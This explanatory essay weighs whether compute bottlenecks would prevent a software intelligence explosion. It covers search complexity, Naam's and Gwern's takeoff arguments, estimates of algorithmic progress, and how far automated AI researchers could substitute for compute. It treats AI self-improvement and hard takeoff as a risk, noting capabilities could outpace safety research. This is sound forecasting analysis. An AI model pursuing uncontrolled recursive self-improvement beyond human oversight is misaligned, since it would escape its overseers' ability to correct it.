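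The numbers are invented, and nobody seems to know the real size of the backlog. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much of AI development depends on open-ended research and how much on improving well-specified scores. If most of it is the latter, compute may remain the main limit for a long time. The backlog would also last longer if each domain needed more compute as the easy gains ran out. In some domains, the compute needed grows exponentially.

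## Exponentially hard problems and faster computers

When a search looks several steps ahead, the computation it needs can grow exponentially with the number of steps. If a chess program considers b moves at each turn and looks d turns ahead, it has to score b^d sequences of moves. With ten moves per turn, that makes 10,000 sequences for four turns and a million for six. A computer a thousand times faster can score a thousand times as many sequences in the same time, which lets the program look three more turns ahead.

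In a search with b options per level, multiplying compute by k adds log k / log b levels of depth. If the world's stock of AI chips keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, a search with ten options per level that used the whole stock would gain about one level every two years, so exponential growth in compute would produce only linear growth in depth. The gains are smaller when there are more options. A chess player has about 35 legal moves per turn and a Go player about 250, so a thousandfold increase in compute adds just under two levels in chess and little more than one in Go.

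Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, found that performance improved by roughly the same amount each time computing power was multiplied by the same factor. A tenfold increase was associated with 242 more Elo rating points in chess, 246 more in Go, and 6.7 more points out of 100 in predicting the shapes of proteins. It was also associated with three-day temperature forecasts whose error was about a third of a degree Fahrenheit smaller. The US weather agency increased its computing power nearly a trillionfold between 1956 and 2017. The error of its three-day forecasts fell from 5.8 degrees in 1972 to 3.0 in 2017.

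These figures are correlations. Methods improved over the same years that computers got faster, so some of the progress attributed to compute may have come from better methods. The protein figure is based on only five models.

### Alpha-beta pruning

A better method can produce the same result with much less compute. Most chess programs have long used alpha-beta pruning, which skips moves that cannot affect the final choice. Suppose a program has found that move A leads to an even position. It then examines move B and finds that the opponent's first reply wins its queen. B is already worse than A, so the program drops it without examining the other replies. It still chooses the same move as a full search would.

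The reduction in work depends on the order in which the program examines moves. In the best case, it always tries the best move first, and then a single good reply is enough to rule out each inferior move. About half the levels no longer multiply the work, so the number of positions examined falls from b^d to about b^(d/2). With ten moves per turn, a program that can examine a million positions now reaches about 12 levels instead of six. Reaching 12 levels through faster computers alone would take a million times as much compute, or nearly 12 years of growth at 3.3-fold a year.

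Pruning also makes later chips more useful, because a thousandfold increase in compute adds six levels instead of three. The compute needed still grows exponentially with depth, but more slowly.

To try the best moves first, however, a program must already have some idea of which moves are best. If it tries moves in the worst order, pruning saves nothing. Programs usually find a good order through quick, shallow searches and rules of thumb, such as looking at captures first. Good guesses about where to look therefore reduce the amount of computation needed.

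Alpha-beta pruning works because one strong reply is enough to refute a move in chess. Other domains have structure that helps even more. In the earlier example of the combination lock, the clicking dials cut the number of tries from b^d to b × d. Because this number no longer grew exponentially, a thief who worked a thousand times faster could open a lock with a thousand times as many dials. Finding a better-structured domain can therefore help more than many years of growth in compute.

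Better methods have greatly improved computer chess. Thompson and colleagues cite a study which found that a modern chess program running on a 1994 desktop computer would have played at Garry Kasparov's level. Deep Blue, which beat him, was a supercomputer that examined 200 million positions a second.

### Naam's argument against a takeoff

In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, the science fiction writer Ramez Naam argues that a "hard takeoff", in which an AI designs ever better successors in ever less time, almost certainly won't happen, because the computation needed to solve most interesting problems grows faster than their size. Computational chemists have trillions of times more computing power per dollar than in the 1950s, yet they still cannot exactly model any system with more than a few electrons. Their fastest approximations, which are also the least accurate, take on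 the order of N² steps for a problem of size N.

Naam then supposes that designing intelligence is also an N² problem. In his example, a human team builds an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team. That AI can build one 40 per cent more intelligent than itself, but the next gain is only 19 per cent. The gains keep shrinking, and together they double the first AI's intelligence.

A simple rule produces these figures. If the team's ability is 1, each designer builds a successor with ability 2 × √(its own ability). The sequence runs 2, 2.83, 3.36, 3.67 and approaches 4. For a problem that costs N^k, the square root becomes a k-th root, and the ceiling is 2^(k/(k−1)):

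| Exponent k | Ceiling, as a multiple of the human team's ability |
|---|---|
| 1 | none |
| 1.1 | 2,048 |
| 1.25 | 32 |
| 1.5 | 8 |
| 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 2.8 |

Naam concludes that AI will not take off unless the difficulty of creating intelligence grows linearly or very close to linearly. But with an exponent of 1.1, the process would stop only when AI was 2,000 times as able as the team that started it, which would still be cause for concern. Naam takes his exponent of 2 from an analogy with chemistry and offers no measurement to support it.

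The ceiling also depends on each designer starting from scratch, with the same amount of time and compute as the one before. If designers can build on earlier work and k = 2, ability grows at a steady rate without a ceiling, though this would still not be an explosion. At twice the ability, the next unit of improvement takes twice as much work, but the designer also works twice as fast.

Naam's other evidence is Intel, which used tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores to design better processors. The new processors then ran the software for designing the next ones, yet the time for each doubling stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that a technology can help improve itself without its progress accelerating. It is weaker evidence about AI systems that do all the research, because Intel's chips made its tools faster but could not replace its engineers.

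### P versus NP

In a follow-up post, Naam suggests that improving intelligence may be exponentially hard, like finding the shortest route through a set of cities (the travelling salesman problem). This raises the best-known open question in computer science, whether P equals NP. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size N, such as N² or N³. NP is the class for which a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly.

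The question "Is there a route through these cities shorter than 1,000 kilometres?" is in NP, because adding up the distances along a proposed route is easy. Finding such a route may be much harder. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, though nobody has proved it. Every NP problem has a fast way to check a proposed solution, but if P and NP differ, that is not always enough to make the search for one feasible.

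Naam's calculation with N² does not depend on whether P = NP, since a problem that takes N² steps is in P. Even his exponential version gets limited support from P ≠ NP. Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who points out that P ≠ NP would limit all ordinary digital computers and plausibly human brains as well. It would not show how the two compare. To outdo people, an AI would only need imperfect methods that work better than theirs.

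### Gwern's replies

Gwern Branwen, an independent essayist, reconstructs the complexity argument step by step and thinks every step is doubtful. The argument is that the tasks that matter are computationally hard, so even the best AI solves only slightly larger problems than people do. Slightly larger problems bring slightly larger rewards, which never add up to much, even across many AIs.

Complexity results often describe the hardest cases a method could face, but the cases people care about may be much easier. Researchers have found the shortest route for a problem with 85,900 stops, even though the number of possible routes has more than 386,000 digits. They can solve larger problems approximately. By 2007, they had found a route through 1,904,711 places around the world that was at most 0.0474 per cent longer than the shortest possible route.

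Another way out is to change the problem. A warehouse robot that can't easily locate itself by sight can follow barcodes on the floor. Protein folding, which Naam lists among the problems that stayed hard despite faster computers, has also become much easier. A medium-sized protein might have 10^300 possible shapes, far too many to search. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which Gwern points to, avoids this exponential search by predicting the shape, but it needed structures that laboratories had already measured to learn from.

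Some problems are hard even in typical cases and can't be solved by approximation. Cryptographers choose such problems deliberately, and an approximately correct key won't decrypt a message. Chaotic systems are hard to forecast for a different reason. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020) gives the example of an object whose position each second is the square of its previous position, minus 1.9. If the starting position is wrong by a ten-billionth of a metre, the forecast fails after 49 seconds. Measuring the start a million times more precisely extends the forecast only to 74 seconds. More search would not help, because the missing information has to be measured.

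Gwern also replies that complexity classes ignore how fast a particular machine runs, and that an AI can acquire more hardware. How much this helps depends on the problem. A thousand times more compute lets an AI solve an N² problem about 32 times as large, but adds only three levels to a search with ten options per level. For exponential problems, then, more hardware helps little unless the AI's compute keeps multiplying, and in that case compute would determine how fast the AI progresses.

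### When small advantages matter

Small differences in skill can have large effects. In chess, a player with D more Elo points than the opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)) points per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as half. The 242 points associated with ten times more compute would raise a program's expected score against an otherwise equal opponent from 50 to 80 per cent. Gwern compares the program Komodo in 2016 with Magnus Carlsen at his peak. Komodo was rated 476 points higher, so it should score 94 per cent against him and, ignoring draws, win 99.8 per cent of five-game matches.

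*Limits of the Technological Singularity* argues for the opposite conclusion, but one of its experiments fits Gwern's reply. It tested the chess program Stockfish on 100 middle-game positions. Once the program was examining about half a million possibilities per move, each further doubling changed its choice only about 5 per cent of the time. The paper accepts that a player who finds a better move 5 per cent of the time, and never a worse one, will win 60 to 70 per cent of games. The extra search therefore looks much more valuable when measured by games won than by moves changed.

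The unit of measurement also affects the finding that exponential growth in compute produces linear progress. Elo is a logarithmic scale on which 242 more points multiply the odds of winning by four. Measured in odds, chess performance has an elasticity of about 0.6 with respect to compute, so returns still diminish, but much less than when measured in Elo points. Temperature errors are not on a logarithmic scale, so the small gains in weather forecasting are harder to attribute to the choice of unit.

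The same difficulty arises with AI itself. A post on the forum LessWrong, *intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data*, gives a very rough guess that each tenfold increase in effective compute (which counts better algorithms as well as more chips) adds 50 IQ points. A commenter objects that the shape of the curves behind such estimates comes from how people design and choose benchmarks. Even if the guess is right, it doesn't show how much more an AI could do with those points. If every 50 points doubled the number of research problems an AI could solve, that number would grow exponentially as IQ grew steadily.

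Gwern adds that small advantages compound. If a research result depends on ten steps and an AI does each 10 per cent better, their combined effect is about 2.6 times as large. This is a good reason to expect large consequences from a modest lead, especially in business or war, where it is enough to beat a rival, but a weaker reason to expect a takeoff. An AI improving itself has no rival to beat and must still find the next improvement, which may be harder to find than the last.

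### Many copies

Gwern's last reply is that an AI could change the world without being better than a person at any single task, because its owners can run many copies. A person needs 15 years or more to become a Go champion, while copying AlphaZero to another computer takes almost no time. The novelist William Hertling made a similar reply to Naam in *the singularity is still closer than it appears* (2014). The best chess program can run on millions of computers, far more than there are strong human players.

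But Hertling agreed with Naam that there would be no hard takeoff, because an AI would have to test its ideas. He imagined an AI that needed 10,000 computers and had 1,000 ideas for improving itself. If each idea took ten hours of training and two of testing, and the AI could try only one at a time, a single round of trying all 1,000 would take 1.4 years.

Copies of an AI are most useful when there are many separate problems. A thousand copies can work on a thousand problems at once, but if they share one search with ten options per level, they reach only three levels deeper than a single copy. Whether copies could produce an intelligence explosion therefore depends partly on whether AI research consists of many separate problems or a few deep ones.

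Gwern also points out that an intelligence explosion could matter even if it eventually stopped, since it could stop well above human ability. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* warns that faster progress could be dangerous if AI capabilities outpace safety research and society's ability to respond. So even if Naam is right about the ceiling, AI that stays below it could be a serious concern.

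Naam's argument does not rule out an intelligence explosion, and Gwern's replies do not show that one is likely. Complexity theory places limits on which large problems anyone can solve exactly, but we cannot infer from it whether designing a better AI is subject to those limits, or how much capability each further unit of search adds. In Naam's model, the ceiling is four times the human team's ability with an exponent of 2, and 2,048 times with an exponent of 1.1. We can find out which exponent is closer to the true value only by measuring AI research.

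## How much past progress came from more compute?

Language models have improved because developers trained them with more compute and better methods. Both changes happened over the same years, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. Researchers try to separate the two effects by estimating how well a new model would have done if its developers had kept the old methods and only added compute.

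### Effective compute

Suppose a laboratory's first model used 100 units of training compute and scored 50 points on a test. The laboratory knows from other models trained the same way that ten times more compute adds 10 points. Two years later, it trains a new model with 2,000 units, which scores 73. With the old method, twenty times more compute would have added only 13 points. The other 10 points would have taken another tenfold increase, so the new method is ten times as efficient, a gain of about 3.2-fold a year.

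Effective compute is algorithmic efficiency multiplied by training compute. In this example, efficiency has grown 10-fold and training compute 20-fold, so effective compute has grown 200-fold. On a logarithmic scale, training compute accounts for 57 per cent of that growth, and better methods account for the rest.

Researchers estimate the contribution of better methods as a residual, the progress left over after they account for training compute. Cunningham and colleagues point out that economists estimate technology's contribution to economic growth the same way. Anything that raises a model's score without adding training compute, including better data, therefore counts as algorithmic progress.

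The residual also depends heavily on how many points compute alone would have added. If a tenfold increase in compute adds 7 points instead of 10, the twentyfold increase explains only 9 points. The remaining 14 points then equal the gain from a further hundredfold increase in compute. Comparing the same two models would then imply that efficiency grew almost tenfold a year.

### Estimates of efficiency growth

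Most later work starts from the estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected over 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 and looked at each model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next word of a text. An established formula relates the loss L to the size of the model and the amount of training text:

L = E + a/N^α + b/D^β.

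N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network, and D is the amount of training text. E is the loss that no model can avoid, and the other letters are constants. Ho and colleagues multiplied N and D by factors that grow each year, as if newer models were larger and had been trained on more text than they really were. They then found the yearly growth in each factor that best fitted the data. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so multiplying the two yearly growth factors gives the yearly growth in efficiency.

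"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about five to 14 months, so efficiency grew almost threefold a year. Growth in compute still contributed more to the overall improvement. The estimate covers only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text.

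Estimates made in other ways are similar. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), a forum post, quotes a guess of about fourfold a year from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. It also cites a study of open-model prices, which estimated about threefold after adjusting for cheaper hardware.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) measures progress on practical tasks instead of text prediction. It uses METR's time horizon, which is the human working time needed for software tasks that an AI agent completes half the time. In two families of models, ten times more training compute went with a horizon about 2.8 times as long. The horizon has doubled about every seven months, or grown 3.3-fold a year. By that relationship, this implies that effective compute, which counts better methods as extra compute, grew about 14-fold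 a year. Training compute grew roughly fourfold a year, which leaves about 3.5-fold for better methods, with a 95 per cent interval of 2 to 37.

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho, Denain and colleagues combined 38 benchmarks into a single capability score, which let them compare models that had never been tested on the same benchmark. The research institute Epoch AI uses this approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). To isolate the effect of compute, the researchers compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama family, because each generation used the same training recipe throughout. They attributed the rise in frontier models' scores that compute did not explain to better methods.

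Ho, Denain and colleagues estimate the gain from better methods at about sixfold a year, with a range from 1 to 50. The first two Llama generations give estimates of fivefold and fourfold. In Llama 3.1, extra compute raised the score less, so more of the progress has to be attributed to better methods, and the estimate rises to 20-fold. The researchers are suspicious of that figure but found no strong reason to exclude it.

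Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate of tenfold a year from *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 Epoch AI newsletter by Anson Ho. The highest figures, 16- to 60-fold, come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a 2025 analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the dangers of advanced AI. The analysis fits a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached some level of capability with less training compute than any earlier model. It measures how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability falls.

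The last column below shows the share of growth in effective compute, on a logarithmic scale, that would come from training compute if it grew 4.5-fold a year.

| Source | What it measures | Yearly growth in efficiency | Share from compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3 (1.8–5.3) | 58% |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Time horizon, including later training | 3.5 (2–37) | 55% |
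| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Combined benchmark score | 6 (1–50) | 46% |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | All stages of training | 10 | 40% |
| MIRI | Catching up with earlier models | 16–60 | not comparable |

These shares are very uncertain. Across the 2025 range, compute would account for anywhere from 28 to 100 per cent of the growth.

Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year, faster than the stock of AI chips, which grows about 3.3-fold. Training runs can outgrow the stock only if they last longer, use the chips more fully, or take up a larger share of them. Each of these has a limit, so growth in training compute will probably slow towards that of the stock. With efficiency growing threefold a year, effective compute would then grow about tenfold instead of 13.5-fold.

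### Why the estimates differ

The higher estimates mostly include post-training, the stages after pretraining in which developers teach a model to follow instructions, solve problems and use tools. They also cover more recent years. Since 2024, developers have released reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress on three of four capability measures became two to three times as fast with these models. Those three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so progress elsewhere may have sped up less.

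Reasoning models also use much more inference compute. An estimate that counts only training compute includes the resulting gains under better methods, even though some of those gains come from running more chips for longer. The recent figures may therefore understate the contribution of compute. They are also less reliable because, as Cunningham and colleagues note, there is little good data on the training compute of models released since 2024.

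The estimate also depends on which models are chosen. When Ho, Denain and colleagues looked at the models with the most efficient methods at each date, instead of the most capable ones, their estimate rose from sixfold to ninefold. MIRI selects models in a similar way. Developers who are catching up can also train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, and the small model's training compute then doesn't include the compute used to build the larger one. Ho, Denain and colleagues dropped such models for this reason.

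Catching up also depends on methods spreading between companies. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that if a leading company keeps its improvements secret, efficiency could grow much more slowly for everyone else. A 60-fold yearly efficiency gain for companies catching up would not mean that the leaders' methods improve 60-fold a year.

### Gains that grow with scale

Most of these estimates assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one. The data behind the 2024 estimate do not show whether this is true, because when Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues tried formulas in which newer methods benefit more from scale, these fitted the data almost as well.

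The 2024 estimate implies that pretraining became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested which inventions were responsible. They replaced the modern components of a small transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, with older ones, one at a time, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss.

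Most components made less than a twofold difference. For example, a newer way of encoding the position of each word made training 1.44 times as efficient. The modern transformer as a whole was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, an older type of network that processes text one word at a time. Multiplying the gains from the separate changes would have given 21.7, which exaggerates their combined effect. Including generous estimates from other studies for better data and other changes not tested in these experiments brought the total to about 76-fold, far short of 22,000.

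Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes. Ten times more compute cut the avoidable part of the loss by about 14 per cent for LSTMs and 19 per cent for transformers, so the transformer's advantage grows with the size of the run. To reach one level of performance, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer, and to reach a higher level it needed 29 times as much. Extrapolating to the compute budgets of 2023 gives a 352-fold reduction in the compute needed when switching from LSTMs to early transformers.

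Another change that mattered more in larger runs was to how developers divided compute between bigger models and more training text. Those who followed a 2020 study might have put most of it into bigger models. A 2022 study found that they should increase both equally. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that this change brought a further 3.7-fold gain at 2023 compute budgets. With the smaller improvements, the total gain was about 3,360-fold, and this change and the previous one account for 88 per cent of it on a logarithmic scale.

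Cunningham and colleagues summarise the study's findings as yearly gains of about 1.5-fold at small scale and 2.5-fold at frontier scale. The latest version of the study gives 2.1-fold at frontier scale, which would raise compute's share of the growth in the table to 67 per cent. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach later found gains of about 1.6-fold a year when data and model size stay fixed.

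The existence of this scale effect is better established than its size. The largest transformers in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the extrapolation to 2023 uses a compute budget tens of thousands of times as large as theirs. That budget follows the trend for notable models in general, not the largest runs. With the same small-scale results, the total gain would be 485-fold if the difference between the slopes for LSTMs and transformers were 25 per cent smaller, and about 36,000-fold if it were 25 per cent larger. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain in these checks. But researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers, and a similar effort might find better settings for large LSTMs.

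### Dividing the credit

When a method's advantage grows with scale, there is no single correct way to divide the credit for progress between the method and compute. Suppose a new method is eight times as efficient as the old one in a small run and 80 times as efficient in a run with 100 times more compute. Moving from a small run with the old method to a large run with the new one raises effective compute 8,000-fold. Compute alone accounts for 100-fold and the method alone for eightfold. The remaining tenfold requires both. On a logarithmic scale, compute's share of the gain is 77 per cent if that tenfold is attributed to compute and 51 per cent if it is attributed to the method.

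Gundlach and colleagues show that the measured rate of progress also depends on the older model used as the baseline. In a series of ever larger transformers that all use the same modern method, efficiency appears to grow by 63 per cent a year when compared with LSTMs, but stays constant at twice that of ordinary transformers. The apparent growth requires no new inventions, because larger training runs get more out of an existing one.

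This evidence makes it plausible that growth in compute explains most of the progress in pretraining up to 2023. The 2024 estimate puts compute's share at somewhat over half, and Gundlach and colleagues' central figure puts it at about two thirds. The share is higher still if we attribute the scale effect to compute. For more recent progress, the sixfold and tenfold estimates put training compute's share below half, though part of the rest comes from inference compute.

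Compute can account for a large share of past growth without being the input that would help most now, as with the two hypothetical laboratories described earlier. Other inputs may also be scarce. If a shortage of good data had held models back over the same period, it would appear in these calculations only as slower algorithmic progress.

### If training runs stopped growing

Gundlach and colleagues' results also imply that if training runs had stayed small, the inventions of 2012 to 2023 would have made them less than 100 times as efficient, instead of thousands of times. Some of what looked like steady progress from invention therefore depended on growing compute.

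Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme case with the formula

C = min(A, T) × T,

where C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T is 100, improving A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Improving A further, even to 1,000, adds nothing until the laboratory has more compute. If compute stopped growing, capability would stagnate at T², however good the algorithms became.

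Real progress would probably not stop so abruptly. A laboratory that kept its runs at today's size would no longer gain from scaling up existing methods, but a new method could still bring a large improvement. If someone had invented the transformer only in 2023, developers could have made their runs hundreds of times more efficient without enlarging them. Progress on fixed compute would depend on how often researchers found such methods.

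A method that works best in very large runs may look unimpressive in a small test, or even make a small model worse. Gundlach and colleagues therefore expect limits on compute to slow the discovery of new methods as well as their use.

Cunningham and colleagues offer a reason for more optimism. Researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because they expected runs to keep growing and had little reason to look for others. If the supply of compute were fixed, people or AI systems could search for methods that make better use of smaller runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent.

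Cunningham and colleagues report that algorithmic progress cut the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That is about 2.5-fold a year towards a fixed target, well above the 1.5-fold they report for small scale. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the first measures training time and the second measures arithmetic operations. The researchers who found the faster methods also worked in a field whose compute was growing quickly, so progress might not continue at the same rate if that growth stopped.

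Whitfill and colleagues predict that halving the growth rate of compute would halve the growth rate of AI time horizons. This follows largely from their assumption, made partly for simplicity, that experimental compute is the only input to algorithmic progress. When they add human researchers as an input and assume the number of researchers keeps growing at its recent rate, the growth of time horizons slows by about 45 per cent instead of 50. Neither calculation allows for rapid growth in the number of AI systems doing research.

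## Can more research labour make up for a shortage of compute?

Once AI systems can do the work of AI researchers, a company could have a thousand times as much research labour long before it has a thousand times as many chips. How much faster its software would then improve depends on how much thinking can replace experiments.

AI researchers need experiments because they can rarely tell in advance whether an idea will work. They train a small model with the new method, compare it with one that uses the old method, and repeat the comparison with larger models if the result looks promising. The larger tests take a lot of compute, but some improvements, such as the transformer's advantage over older networks, look unimpressive without them. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reports that the improvements that help most at large scale also tend to take the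 most compute to find and validate. If this is generally true, researchers who can run only small tests will miss many of the most valuable ideas.

### How laboratories divide their compute

Epoch AI estimates that only about 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024 went to final training runs. Its figure for total spending is based on documents OpenAI gave investors in September 2024, which put training compute at $3 billion and research compute at $1 billion. The research figure was one year's share of a cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which brings research compute for 2024 to $2 billion and the total to $5 billion. It then estimated the cost of the final run for each model OpenAI released around that time. The run for GPT-4.5, for example, probably took between 40,000 and 100,000 chips and between 90 and 165 days. Epoch AI put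 the cost of all the final runs at about $500 million.

Final training runs also took a minority of R&D compute spending at two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, used the accounts that both companies published when they went public. Final runs took 12.3 per cent of Z.ai's $216 million in R&D compute spending and 22.6 per cent of MiniMax's $141 million. The MiniMax figure depends heavily on a rough estimate for one video model, and it falls to about 12 per cent if the company's video models are excluded.

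The other 80 to 90 per cent paid for testing ideas, but also for synthetic training data and for models that the companies never released. Denain and Wu measure spending, and experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so experiments' share of the arithmetic operations is probably smaller than their share of the spending. Still, testing ideas seems to cost these companies much more than training the models they release.

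AI systems that do research need chips too. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's July 2026 announcement of GPT-5.6, in which the company said that the share of its research compute going to "internal coding inference" (running its own models to write code for its staff) had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must have started at 1 per cent or less, and Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on its current size. OpenAI also reported that by mid-August 2026 its median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day, at the prices it charges customers.

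A company can therefore now turn compute into research labour, so it has to choose how many chips run AI researchers and how many run their experiments. OpenAI evidently thought that more coding labour was worth the chips. The choice would be harder with a fixed stock of chips, but OpenAI's total computing power quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, so it may not have had to give up any experiments.

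### The analogy with manufacturing

People who think compute would block a software intelligence explosion can accept that AI researchers would waste less of it, by choosing experiments more carefully and stopping hopeless ones early. But once the waste was gone, progress would depend on how many experiments the chips could run. As the easy ideas ran out, each new one would take more experiments, so progress on a fixed stock of chips would slow.

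In a post quoted by Forethought, Epoch AI says that nobody has a good estimate of how well insight can replace experiments in AI research, but that inputs in the rest of the economy are often complements. As an example, it cites Oberfield and Raval's 2014 estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in US manufacturing. Epoch AI argues that, with that value, a software-only explosion would fizzle out before efficiency improved tenfold.

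Tom Davidson, who wrote the Forethought note, reconstructs the argument with the constant-elasticity formula, though he is not sure that Epoch AI reached its conclusion this way. An elasticity of 0.7 corresponds to a p of about −0.4, which limits software progress to five or six times today's pace, however many researchers there are. That limit alone would not end the explosion so early, because at six times today's pace, efficiency that now triples every year would improve tenfold in about four months. New ideas would also have to become harder to find very quickly.

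Manufacturing is also only one example. Davidson has heard of economic estimates of p that range from −1.2 to −0.15. With equal weights on labour and compute, the ceiling could be from just under twice to about 100 times today's pace.

### Davidson's replies

Davidson considers all these estimates a weak guide to AI research, and expects most of their faults to make compute look like a tighter bottleneck than it is. The estimates typically come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two, and in the earlier table, doubling labour has almost the same effect for every value of p. But an intelligence explosion would raise the ratio of labour to compute by several orders of magnitude.

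Estimates over longer periods also tend to show more substitution. A factory that suddenly doubles its workforce can't do much with the extra workers while it has the same machines, but over the years it can reorganise production to make better use of them. Davidson, who takes this explanation from the economist Charles Jones, suggests that fast-thinking AI systems could reorganise AI research in days or weeks. This seems optimistic, since they would have to find out which new research methods are effective, and that could take many experiments.

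His point about the quality of labour is stronger, because the economic estimates only cover adding workers, not making them cleverer or faster. In a survey that Davidson cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at an AI company were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. The median answer was six times. If they are right, raising everyone to a level that some people already reach would speed up progress about as much as the manufacturing estimate allows for unlimited labour. The comparison is inexact because companies already employ some of those excellent people, and eight guesses are weak evidence.

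Davidson also finds the ceilings hard to believe. Unlimited superintelligent researchers could have much better ideas, learn more from small experiments and make every part of the software more efficient. He thinks it implausible that they would speed up progress less than tenfold, and somewhat implausible that the speed-up would be less than thirtyfold. He expects manufacturing to be a misleading comparison because a washing-machine factory has nothing like a small experiment that predicts the result of a large one. He concludes that p is most likely between −0.2 and 0. But he admits that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling, and his argument relies on his own judgement of how much superintelligent researchers could speed up progress, which is the quantity in dispute.

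In principle, thought can replace experiments completely, because enough AI systems working as researchers could do all the arithmetic of a neural network in their heads. Davidson offers this only as a toy example. It would not help on a fixed stock of chips, because the AI researchers would use far more compute than the experiment they replaced.

If p is between −0.2 and 0, Davidson expects compute to make little difference until labour has grown to about 100,000 times its starting level. But with only a thousand times as much labour, research runs about three times as fast when p is 0 as when p is −0.2.

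Davidson's overall estimate, which he calls very tentative, is a 10 to 40 per cent chance of a software intelligence explosion "despite compute bottlenecks". By his definition, effective training compute would have to rise at least 100,000-fold in less than a year without any new hardware, so a 1,000-fold rise would not count. The estimate is therefore not the probability that compute is no bottleneck, or that AI will start to accelerate its own progress.

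The slower software improves now, the harder this definition is to meet. If efficiency triples every year, a 100,000-fold gain normally takes ten and a half years, so the pace would have to average more than ten times today's. The manufacturing estimate would rule that out. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, as the higher estimates suggest, the same gain normally takes five years, so the pace would have to average just over five times today's, which is close to the manufacturing ceiling.

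### Whitfill and Wu's two estimates

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure substitution in AI research itself. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek for the years 2014 to 2024. In their model, algorithmic efficiency A improves at the rate

θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ.

K is research compute, L is research labour, and F is the constant-elasticity formula. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects the search for new improvements. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for researchers getting in each other's way, and θ is a constant. Once AI systems can replace human researchers, L grows in proportion to A, because more efficient software lets the same chips run more AI systems.

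Whether efficiency then grows explosively on fixed chips depends on the elasticity of substitution:

| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for explosive growth | Result if φ = 0.4, λ = 0.8, γ = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | φ + λ > 1 | 1.2, explosion |
| Exactly 1 | φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1 | 0.67, no explosion |
| Below 1 | φ > 1 | 0.4, no explosion |

Here γ is the weight on compute, and the values in the last column are invented. If the elasticity is below 1, extra labour eventually stops helping, so growth can explode only if each improvement makes the next one much easier to find. In that case, a fixed team of human researchers could also cause explosive growth, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

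The middle row shows that compute can prevent an explosion even without a ceiling on the pace. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimate that compute accounts for about two thirds of what a leading AI company spends on research, so if the elasticity of substitution is 1, one per cent more labour adds only a third of a per cent to research effort. This cuts the benefit of automated researchers to a third, and all of their central estimates fall below the threshold for an explosion.

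To estimate the elasticity, Whitfill and Wu looked at how companies responded to prices. If a company can easily replace labour with compute, it will use much more compute per employee when wages rise relative to the price of compute. In the cost-minimising case,

log(K/L) = constant + σ × log(w/r),

where w is the wage, r is the price of compute and σ is the elasticity of substitution. If wages double relative to the price of compute, and the company then uses twice as much compute per employee, σ is 1. If it uses four times as much, σ is 2, and if it changes nothing, σ is 0.

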